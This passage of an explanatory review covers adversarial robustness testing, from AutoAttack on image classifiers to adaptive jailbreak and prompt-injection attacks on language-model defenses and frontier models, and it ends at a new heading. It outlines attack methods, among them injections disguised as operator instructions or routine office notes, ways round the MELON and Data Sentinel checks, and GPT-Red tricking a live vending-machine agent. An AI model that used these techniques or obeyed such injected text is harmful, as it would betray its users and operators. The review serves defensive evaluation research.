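By 2020, new defenses needed independent testing, but skilled attackers didn't have time to break each one by hand. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack, a fixed set of attack algorithms that compute new images for each model they test.

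AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the network misclassify. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses no gradients, which helps against masking. One of the PGD versions also uses a loss that corrects for extreme confidence. Multiplying all of a network's category scores by 1,000 would not change its decisions, but it could make the usual loss so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero.

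Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, without tuning it for individual defenses. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on the AutoAttack test. They run the test themselves and flag results that look unreliable. If anyone finds an attack that lowers a listed model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that lower accuracy too. In early 2021 the top CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the test was far from saturated.

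Tramèr and colleagues' objection that adaptive attacks can't be automated still applies, so RobustBench excludes defenses that a standard attack can't test reliably: those with zero gradients, random components, or an optimization procedure that runs during classification. The leaderboard's scores are trustworthy partly because it leaves out the defenses most likely to get misleadingly high scores. Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders so that developers don't start fitting their defenses to AutoAttack.

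Habibi and colleagues' own defense has a random component. They tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws, and added transferred attacks, gradient-free attacks and a range of attack strengths to check for masking. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. These checks are much better than those of 2017, but earlier random defenses fared badly, so it would be sensible to wait for outsiders to attack this one before relying on the figure.

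### The problem with a single limit

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at one size of change for each kind of limit. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness is a curve showing how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, and that the curves of two models can cross. They ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten sizes, and 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking when the limit applied to the overall size of the change.

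Some reshuffling is unsurprising, because at very small sizes the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy. In the most common setting, where the limit applied to each color value separately, only one pair of models reversed order above the standard size.

The kind of limit on the attacker made a larger difference. One kind allows only small changes to each value, which the attacker can spread across the whole image. Another limits the sum of all changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values. One model trained against the first kind of attack had 66.5% robust accuracy when AutoAttack used that limit, but 9.1% under the second. A model trained against the second kind had 35.5% under the first limit and 52.0% under the second. A buyer who looked only at a leaderboard for the first limit would choose the first model, which is highly vulnerable to concentrated changes.

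Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how far it is from the best available attack. They built larger collections of attacks that search for the smallest change that fools a model, and measured how close a chosen subset came to the whole collection's best result. On 13 models they hadn't used to choose the subset, it reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack when the overall size of the change was limited. When the change to each color value was limited instead, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by 0.2 points more than the subset. So the standard scores seem fairly accurate for the narrow quantity they measure. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the new collection, which uses only gradient attacks, can't faithfully test defenses that mask gradients.

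Certified defenses offer a way out of the cycle of attacks and defenses by proving that no change within a certain distance of an image will alter the classifier's answer, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the proof doesn't show that the answer was right. If an attacker has already altered the image, the proof may hold for a wrong answer. A typical proof also doesn't cover other kinds of changes, such as rotating the image.

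### What carries over to language models

The lesson about stored attacks applies directly to other AI systems, as do several of the checks. If a simple attack works better than a sophisticated one, or a transferred attack works better than a direct one, the tester should suspect a problem with the attack that was expected to be stronger before crediting the defense.

Much of the machinery doesn't carry over. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the problems have become harder in all three respects:

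- **Defining them.** An image attack has a clear goal and a numerical limit. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.
- **Solving them.** Color values can change gradually, but text changes a word or a piece of a word at a time, so gradients are a much poorer guide. In 2025, people still found better attacks than automated methods did. Adversarial training is also harder without a strong automatic attack to train against.
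- **Evaluating them.** A program can check whether a classifier said "truck", but a jailbreak usually needs a grader that can be wrong. A defense that used the grader itself as a filter would get a perfect score by definition. Developers also update their models without notice, so another researcher may be unable to repeat a test.

A text version of AutoAttack would therefore be much harder to build, and a low success rate from one would be weaker evidence of robustness. The argument is strongest for jailbreaks, since prompt injections are easier to score. Automated attacks on agents have also improved since 2025, as AutoDojo shows.

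Rando and colleagues note that the image problem remains unsolved after a decade, even though it is small and well defined, and they doubt that researchers who can't solve it will do better on a vaguer one. They also discuss the more optimistic views that preventing one type of behavior may be simpler than classifying every image correctly, and that several imperfect layers of defense may be enough in practice. Carlini took part in all three re-evaluations of image defenses and helped break most of the twelve language model defenses in 2025.

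## What happened when adaptive attackers tested language model defenses?

Defenses for language models did about as badly under adaptive attack as the image defenses had. The main evidence is a study of twelve defenses, published in October 2025 by Nasr and thirteen colleagues from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three smaller studies had already found similar weaknesses using other kinds of attacker.

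### Earlier studies

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could get past four jailbreak defenses for Llama 3 8B through conversation. Developers had mostly tested such defenses with automated attacks that send a single message. Li and colleagues gave experienced red-teamers an ordinary chat window. The red-teamers couldn't see inside the model, but they could send as many messages as they liked in at most 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three of them tried to elicit each of 240 HarmBench behaviors, and human reviewers and a language model checked the successes.

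| Defense | Any of six automated attacks | People in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (in its developers' own tests) | 70.4% |

Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one message. The automated attacks also gave a misleading ranking, because CYGNET resisted them better than RR did, but people broke CYGNET more often. Li and colleagues caution that the results don't fairly compare people with programs, since the programs could send only one message. But real users hold conversations, and a one-message test can't show whether a model notices a harmful aim that emerges gradually.

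A second study tested R2D2, a model released with HarmBench and trained to resist an attack called GCG. GCG uses gradients to find a string of text, often gibberish, that makes a model more likely to comply when added after a harmful request. In HarmBench's own tests, GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 6% of the time. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first tried the method that had worked for them on other models, a fixed template plus a random search for a good suffix, but this succeeded only 12% of the time. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one format, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a format that gives the model an example to imitate. This worked on 90% of 50 requests, and on all 50 when they added random search.

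The 6% and 100% figures come from different requests and graders, so they are only roughly comparable. But the 12% and 100% figures come from the same study, and the main difference is that the researchers took R2D2's training into account to get the 100%. The new format was less effective on Llama 2. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, but a custom one worked 72% of the time before any search. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that even a large suite of static attacks can greatly overestimate robustness.

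The third study examined attacks on agents rather than jailbreaks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker had full access to the model and the defense, and optimized a string of text against the two together. The most effective defense had lowered the success rate of ordinary injections on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. The optimized attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense tested on either agent. One trained detector had flagged 61% of the original injections but caught only 1% of the optimized ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

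These success rates are higher than those of ordinary injections against undefended agents, which succeeded only 9% of the time for Llama. The optimized attacks were stronger than the ordinary ones, so the higher rates don't mean that the defenses made the agents weaker. Zhan and colleagues show that attackers can bypass the defenses, but they don't show how much protection the defenses still gave.

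### How the 2025 study worked

Nasr and colleagues tested four kinds of defenses. Prompting defenses change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks trusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage optimized to block jailbreaks. Training defenses change the model itself to resist either jailbreaks (Circuit Breakers) or prompt injection (StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Filtering defenses (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) use a separate detector to block suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defenses (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

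For each defense, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They used gradients only against RPO, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model reads the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. It then writes an attack in each of five rounds, receiving the target's response and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each test item and trained the attacker model to favor attacks that had scored well. Against Data Sentinel, the score stayed low until the attacker found a few examples that partly worked, then rose quickly as it refined them.

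The search attack improves the injections directly, without changing the attacker model's parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier injections and their results, then writes eight new ones. Another language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10 for how close it came to succeeding, because a record of success or failure gives little guidance while every attempt is failing. The program keeps the best injections of different lengths and styles, which makes the search less likely to keep repeating variations of one idea. The attack could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

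The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving an attack after it worked.

The researchers also checked the attacks by hand, because the automated attackers sometimes earned high scores without defeating the defense. When the attacker model could choose both its prompt and the text it was trying to elicit from StruQ, it learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue repeated text, so the target model echoed the string and the score rose, but the higher score wasn't evidence of a weakness in the defense.

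### Results for the twelve defenses

| Family | Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | 4% | 99% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
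| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | – | Over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed-attack results come from a standard AgentDojo injection, except for MetaSecAlign's 2%, which is its developers' own AgentDojo result. A dash marks a defense the researchers tested on other benchmarks. The filters ran in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON ran with Llama 3.3 70B. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do, which was about as high as without the defense.

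Nasr and colleagues summarize their results for Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching by saying that adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate from as low as 1% to above 95%. This summary makes the two defenses look better against fixed attacks than they were. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to the MetaSecAlign model, which held the same fixed attack to 5% by itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

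The results for GPT-5 Mini show more clearly how a fixed test can mislead. When the model had no added defense, the fixed attack never succeeded, but a search-based attack succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

### Why each family failed

Prompting defenses add reminders of what the user wants, but the model must still distinguish text that serves that purpose from text that doesn't. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own task. A stronger focus on finishing the user's task may make a model more likely to take that extra step. RPO's problem was instead that its developers had optimized its passage against existing attacks. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompting defenses and those that worked without them.

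Defenses based on training failed for much the same reason as training on stored adversarial images. Their developers had generated attacks using templates and optimization, then trained the model to resist them. The reinforcement learning attacker got past these defenses mostly by imitating instructions from the system's operator, a form of attack the models had not learned to resist. R2D2 had failed similarly when the attack format changed.

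A filter has to classify text as an attack or not, often without access to the user's request. Successful injections tended to look like routine office notes about a procedure to follow. Such notes contain nothing overtly harmful, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine notes. The filters are also neural networks, so an attacker can optimize a text to fool both the filter and the agent, as Carlini and Wagner had done with image classifiers and their detectors.

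The secret-knowledge defenses failed because an attack can pass the hidden check and still do harm. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, on the assumption that a hijacked model will fail to repeat the key. The successful attacks changed what the model treated as its main task but left it able to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent attempts the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the material it read. But an injection can take effect only when the agent is working on the user's real request. The search found injections that worked this way without any information about MELON, and found more when the researchers supplied a description of how MELON works.

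### People compared with automated search

The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each with a particular defense and model. The search broke 69% of them, while the competition's participants collectively broke all 29.

That comparison favors people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than it did. The researchers think that running several independent searches per scenario would do noticeably better, since results vary a lot from run to run. The participants' combined result is still more relevant to a widely used product, because many people can attack it at once.

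The success rate per submission was far lower than 100%. The organizers ran each challenge with and without the defense, using one pair of user task and attacker goal for each defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If submissions were independent, an attacker would need an average of about nine to succeed without MELON and 250 with it. MELON therefore seems to have made the attack much more laborious, though it didn't stop every attempt.

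Other defenses showed no such benefit. With PromptGuard, the rate per submission rose for five of the six models, though PromptGuard probably wasn't helping the attackers. Participants differed in skill and often resubmitted shorter versions of an attack that had already worked, so these rates are a rough guide at best.

### A second test of the same defenses

In June 2026, another group retested several of these defenses and found much lower attack success rates. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six adaptive attacks on small open models as part of their work on RETA, a defense that trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The strongest attack was a search modeled on the one from the 2025 study. The table compares the share of scenarios that each search broke.

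| Defense | Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.0% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 61% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 95% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

In both studies, fixed attacks made the defenses look far more robust than they were. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful of five fixed attacks beat each of these three defenses less than 6% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded in between 25% and 50% of its scenarios. Part of that increase comes from the choice of scenarios. The fixed attacks ran on all 420, while the adaptive search ran on 40 that the researchers had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable in them.

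In the 2025 study, PIGuard was the most resistant of the three defenses and MetaSecAlign the least. In the 2026 study, the order was reversed, and PIGuard made no difference on Llama 3.1 8B.

Several differences between the tests could explain the gap in the numbers:

- **The attacker model.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the injections in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, a model with only four billion parameters both wrote them and judged how close they came.
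- **The budget.** The 2026 search could make 200 queries per scenario instead of 800. This probably matters less than it seems, because the 2025 search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries.
- **The target models.** Small agents often fail at several-step tasks whoever sets them. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 48.5% of its users' ordinary tasks with no attack present, so it may have failed at some of the attackers' tasks too.
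- **The scenarios.** Choosing vulnerable ones should have raised the success rates, which makes the low rates more surprising.

The researchers chose the 40 scenarios because at least one simple fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model in each. A strong search should therefore have broken nearly all of them when there was no defense, but this one broke only 57.5% on Qwen3-4B and 35.0% on Llama. The image studies showed the same warning sign of a weak attack, so the 25.0% for MetaSecAlign may reflect the weakness of the search as much as the strength of the defense.

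The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker as well as the defense. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues also point out that most researchers withhold their attack code and attacker models to prevent misuse. Other groups then have to rebuild an attack from its description, as happened here, so a reader can't easily tell whether a lower success rate means a stronger defense or a weaker copy of the attack.

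### Were the attackers unrealistic?

The most common objection to the 2025 study is that few real attackers have as much computing power and information as the study's attackers had. The reinforcement learning attack used the probabilities the target assigned to particular outputs, which many commercial services don't reveal. The search against the filters used each filter's confidence score. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually can't watch a stranger's agent fail hundreds of times and adjust the wording after each failure.

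Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how many resources it takes to break them. Computer security experts have long assumed that attackers know how a system is designed, because designs leak and a defense that relies on secrecy then fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take an impossible amount of computation, as in cryptography, but they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

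The results also suggest that many of the attacks took few queries. In the scenarios that the search broke on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. If the agent is publicly available, an attacker can make that many attempts on their own copy before planting the attack. The attack may work less well on the victim's agent, which could have different settings and tools.

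Attackers did better when they knew a defense's design, but they could succeed without knowing it. Search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defense and in 95% with knowledge of its design. The competition's participants didn't know which defenses they faced, and the red-teamers in the 2024 jailbreak study had only a chat window and half an hour.

Still, a success rate after hundreds of queries doesn't measure how much a defense slows attackers down. On GPT-5 Mini, search broke 75% of the scenarios with no added defense, but 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The researchers believe a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they haven't tested this. A company that can limit attempts or close suspicious accounts would benefit from a defense that makes attackers try 250 times instead of nine. Such a defense isn't robust, but it may be worth having,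 and the study wasn't designed to measure its value.

### Can readers compare the twelve rates?

Nasr and colleagues say their attack success rates aren't necessarily comparable across defenses. They followed each defense's original test where they could, so the benchmark, the target model and the definition of success vary. They also used different attacks for different defenses. A reader can't conclude from rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard that PIGuard is the better defense, especially since Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks and PIGuard is meant to stop prompt injections.

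Studies across the field use different graders and numbers of attempts, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that researchers also test on different subsets of the same data. Reproducing earlier results well enough for a fair comparison therefore takes considerable work.

The objection rules out ranking the defenses, but it doesn't weaken the main finding, because a working attack counts against a defense whether or not its success rate is comparable with any other. The researchers ran the same search on the same 80 scenarios against the prompt injection defenses they tested on AgentDojo, so defenses with the same underlying model can be compared. That comparison holds only for that attacker and that model, as the reversal between PIGuard and MetaSecAlign shows.

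The twelve defenses are well-known ones that use a range of techniques, not a random sample, so the results also can't be used to estimate what share of all published defenses would fail. The researchers left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted material, because the attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents work only for some tasks, and they need a different kind of test.

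### Do filters still help against unsophisticated attackers?

Most attackers don't run an evolutionary search, and a filter that stops copied attacks could prevent a lot of harm. Nasr and colleagues largely agree, and call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defense because detectors are easy to install and can block some opportunistic attacks.

In the paper's own data, this depends on the filter. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 30% to zero. PromptGuard reduced it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%, so neither gave much protection even against a published attack that anyone could copy. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a drop few users would tolerate. With PromptGuard, the agent completed 72%.

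Adding more filters doesn't solve the problem either, since the researchers' attacks still worked against several filters combined. Some filters make attacks harder for casual attackers, but a developer should measure how much harder, and how much ordinary work the filters block.

Filters with a narrower task may do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine setups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary application code to check each reply before it reached the user, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking a reply for a known secret is much easier than judging whether any piece of text might be an attack, and an attacker's prompts can't change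 the code's rules. But a check on replies wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a file or sending money.

Other defenses use rules outside the model to decide which of an agent's actions to allow. As of June 2026, nobody yet knew whether attack success rates against these defenses would stay near zero under a strong adaptive attack, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

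## How do the models of 2026 fare under adaptive attack, and can those tests saturate too?

Most of the defenses in the 2025 study were added to existing models. Developers now also train their main models against automated attackers, and the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI do much better than their predecessors on the companies' own adaptive tests. Adaptive attacks still succeed far more often than fixed ones, but some adaptive tests are starting to saturate too.

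### From the first attempt to the fifteenth

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The defender performs a task such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of the defender's input. The attacker has up to 15 rounds. After each round, it receives the defender's reply and the grader's feedback, then writes a new attack. The defender has no record of earlier rounds.

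Each pairing of models went through every scenario five times, for 945 runs in all. The table shows the share of runs in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher rates for 15 rounds in their conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, so more rounds would probably have revealed more failures.

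The attacker writes a new attack even in round one, so the first row isn't quite a fixed test. The researchers also revised the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which partly explains why so few succeeded immediately. And an attacker with 15 attempts would have a better chance than an attacker with one, even without learning anything. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers gave some attackers 15 attempts without letting them see their earlier attacks or the replies. These attackers succeeded in none of 36 runs, while attackers with the full history succeeded in 13 of 36. If seeing the history made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 15,000 such experiments, although the test covered only three scenarios.

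Jain and colleagues then froze the attack sequences from 62 successful runs and replayed them. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally succeeded against, but in 11.8% on the other two models. Those that had originally succeeded against Gemini worked in 73.7% of replays on Gemini and 5.3% on GPT-5.4. A fixed suite built from these Gemini sequences would make Gemini look about 14 times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4, whereas the live attackers succeeded less than twice as often against Gemini as against GPT-5.4.

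The results also depend on the attacker. As attackers, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have measured a success rate of 2.9% against Opus, instead of 7.9%. Models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so even the pooled results may miss methods that a person would try.

The averages hide large differences between scenarios. In one, the defender holds a secret from a previous user's session. Opus revealed it in 30 of 60 further runs, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. In another, the author of a rejected paper supplies forged reviewer scores. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 runs, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

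Even the order of Opus and GPT-5.4 depends on the grader. A broader check, which also searches refusals and quotations for protected text, raises the success rate to 15.2% against Opus but only to 10.8% against GPT-5.4. In some of the extra cases, the response only repeats text the attacker had supplied, so the broader check isn't clearly better.

### Jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and the Fable models

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is also wide for jailbreaks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, using open models without safety training as the attackers. The fixed attacks disguised each request in six standard ways, such as encoding it or splitting it up. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrote the request as something more acceptable but received no feedback. The strongest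 attack was a tree search, in which the attacker wrote several versions, kept the ones that came closest to succeeding, and developed those further for up to three steps.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

These rates count only successes that at least four of five judge models confirmed. The first version of the study required only two of three judges, and tree search scored 11.5% against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. The most lenient of those three judges had approved almost everything it reviewed, so the later rates are more credible.

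The obfuscation rates count each disguise as a separate attempt, which exaggerates the gap. But even if every success against Opus 4.8 had come from a different request, obfuscation would have worked on only about 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

Feedback explains only part of the difference. About half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 worked at the first step, when the attacker had little or no feedback. One-shot persuasion uses no feedback, yet it did almost as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. A disguise written for the particular request seems much more effective than a standard one, even before the attacker learns from refusals.

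Fable 5 resisted every attack in FAR.AI's own tests, so the results depend heavily on the choice of attacks and requests. Franco's requests range from malware to medical advice and trademark misuse, and a success in a milder category is much less serious than a success with malware. However, the study may also have missed some successes, because the judges saw only the replies that an initial grader had flagged.

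### Declining to engage

Under tree search, much of Fable 5's clear advantage over Opus 4.8 in the table came from not answering. Across the persuasion and tree search tests, Fable 5 returned an empty reply 44% of the time, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only answered attempts, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8.

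An empty reply still protects against misuse because the attacker gets nothing, so this part of Fable 5's advantage is real. The adjusted comparison also has a weakness, because the two models answered different sets of prompts. But a model that often declines may also decline legitimate work, and this test couldn't detect that because it included no harmless requests.

The next release, Fable 5.1, did worse. Persuasion succeeded 7.6% of the time, up from 0.4% on Fable 5. A difference in refusals can't explain the change, because the rate among answered attempts also rose, from 0.7% to 9.5%. One category improved, as the success rate of tree search on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

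However, Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may account for some of the increase. He considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. He hasn't run the newer attacker on Fable 5, which would settle the question. Anthropic's system card gives some support for a decline in robustness. In the card, which also discusses Fable 5.1, the company reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

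When the attacker in an adaptive test improves from one run to the next, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the model got worse. A fixed suite avoids that problem.

### Falling rates on Anthropic's tests

Anthropic accepts that fixed suites can give false reassurance, and its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes three prompt injection tests that it describes as adaptive. Two use Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights, and makes 200 attempts on each scenario. The third uses attacks from professional red-teamers against an agent that uses a web browser, with ten attempts per scenario. The table covers both models with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards.

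| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Shade) | Successful attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| | Scenarios broken | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use (Shade) | Successful attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| | Scenarios broken | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use (red-teamers) | Successful attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| | Scenarios broken | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

In the coding test, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than 12, but the number of scenarios broken fell by less than half. The 0.56% success rate is about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, spread over 13 scenarios, so most of those scenarios must have broken only a few times in 200 attempts. Opus 5 therefore made attacks take much more work, but an attacker who made 200 attempts per scenario would still have succeeded in about a third of them. With Anthropic's detectors inspecting incoming material,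 the number of scenarios broken fell to four.

The coding test is only loosely adaptive. Gray Swan optimized the attacker on these same 40 scenarios using an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then ran it on the newest ones. The attacker has had more exposure to the scenarios than a real attacker would, but its training didn't include the model it is now attacking. The attacks on Opus 5 are therefore largely transferred from other models, and transferred attacks are usually weaker than those optimized directly against the target, as they were with image classifiers.

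Part of the improvement over Opus 4.8 could come from this method. If Opus 4.8 was one of the models used to optimize the attacks, its 7.03% would reflect attacks shaped partly around its weaknesses, while Opus 5 would face attacks that were not shaped around its own. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the improvements were also large in the other two tests. Anthropic says the attacker in the computer use test was "optimized directly against the test cases".

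The browser test's 129 environments already contain the attacks, so a new model apparently faces attacks that red-teamers wrote earlier. Anthropic keeps the environments out of training, which prevents memorization but doesn't make the attacks adapt to the new model.

A live bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the latest model directly, would provide better evidence. Anthropic reported such results in earlier system cards, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

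### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, and used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

Each exercise begins with an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or editing code. OpenAI chooses a defender model, a harmful goal and a place for the attack. GPT-Red can usually change only one item that the defender reads, such as a search result or an email. It receives the user's latest message and the item's original text, writes an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on what the defender did. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variations at once, and it often gets the probabilities that the defender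 assigned to its own words.

Automated checks reject GPT-Red's final version of an attack if it breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models. As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

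The first important design choice is to let the attacker revise its attempts. In a trial with a different attacker model, revised attempts succeeded more often than the same number of independent ones, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. The second is to train the attacker against many defenders. Attackers that trained against only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks, the same problem He and colleagues found with earlier attack tools. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

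OpenAI reports that the finished GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the 2025 injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI had not trained it on these scenarios. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

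Some of GPT-Red's lead over human attackers comes from repeated access to the defender. In the same scenarios, an ordinary GPT-5.5 with one try and no access to the target did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could test its attacks. People beat the automated search in the 2025 study of twelve defenses, but the two human results are hard to compare directly because the 2025 result pooled hundreds of participants, while the 13% appears to be an average over human attacks.

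OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and is limited with images, and OpenAI plans to keep using human testers for both.

### When the examiner also trained the pupil

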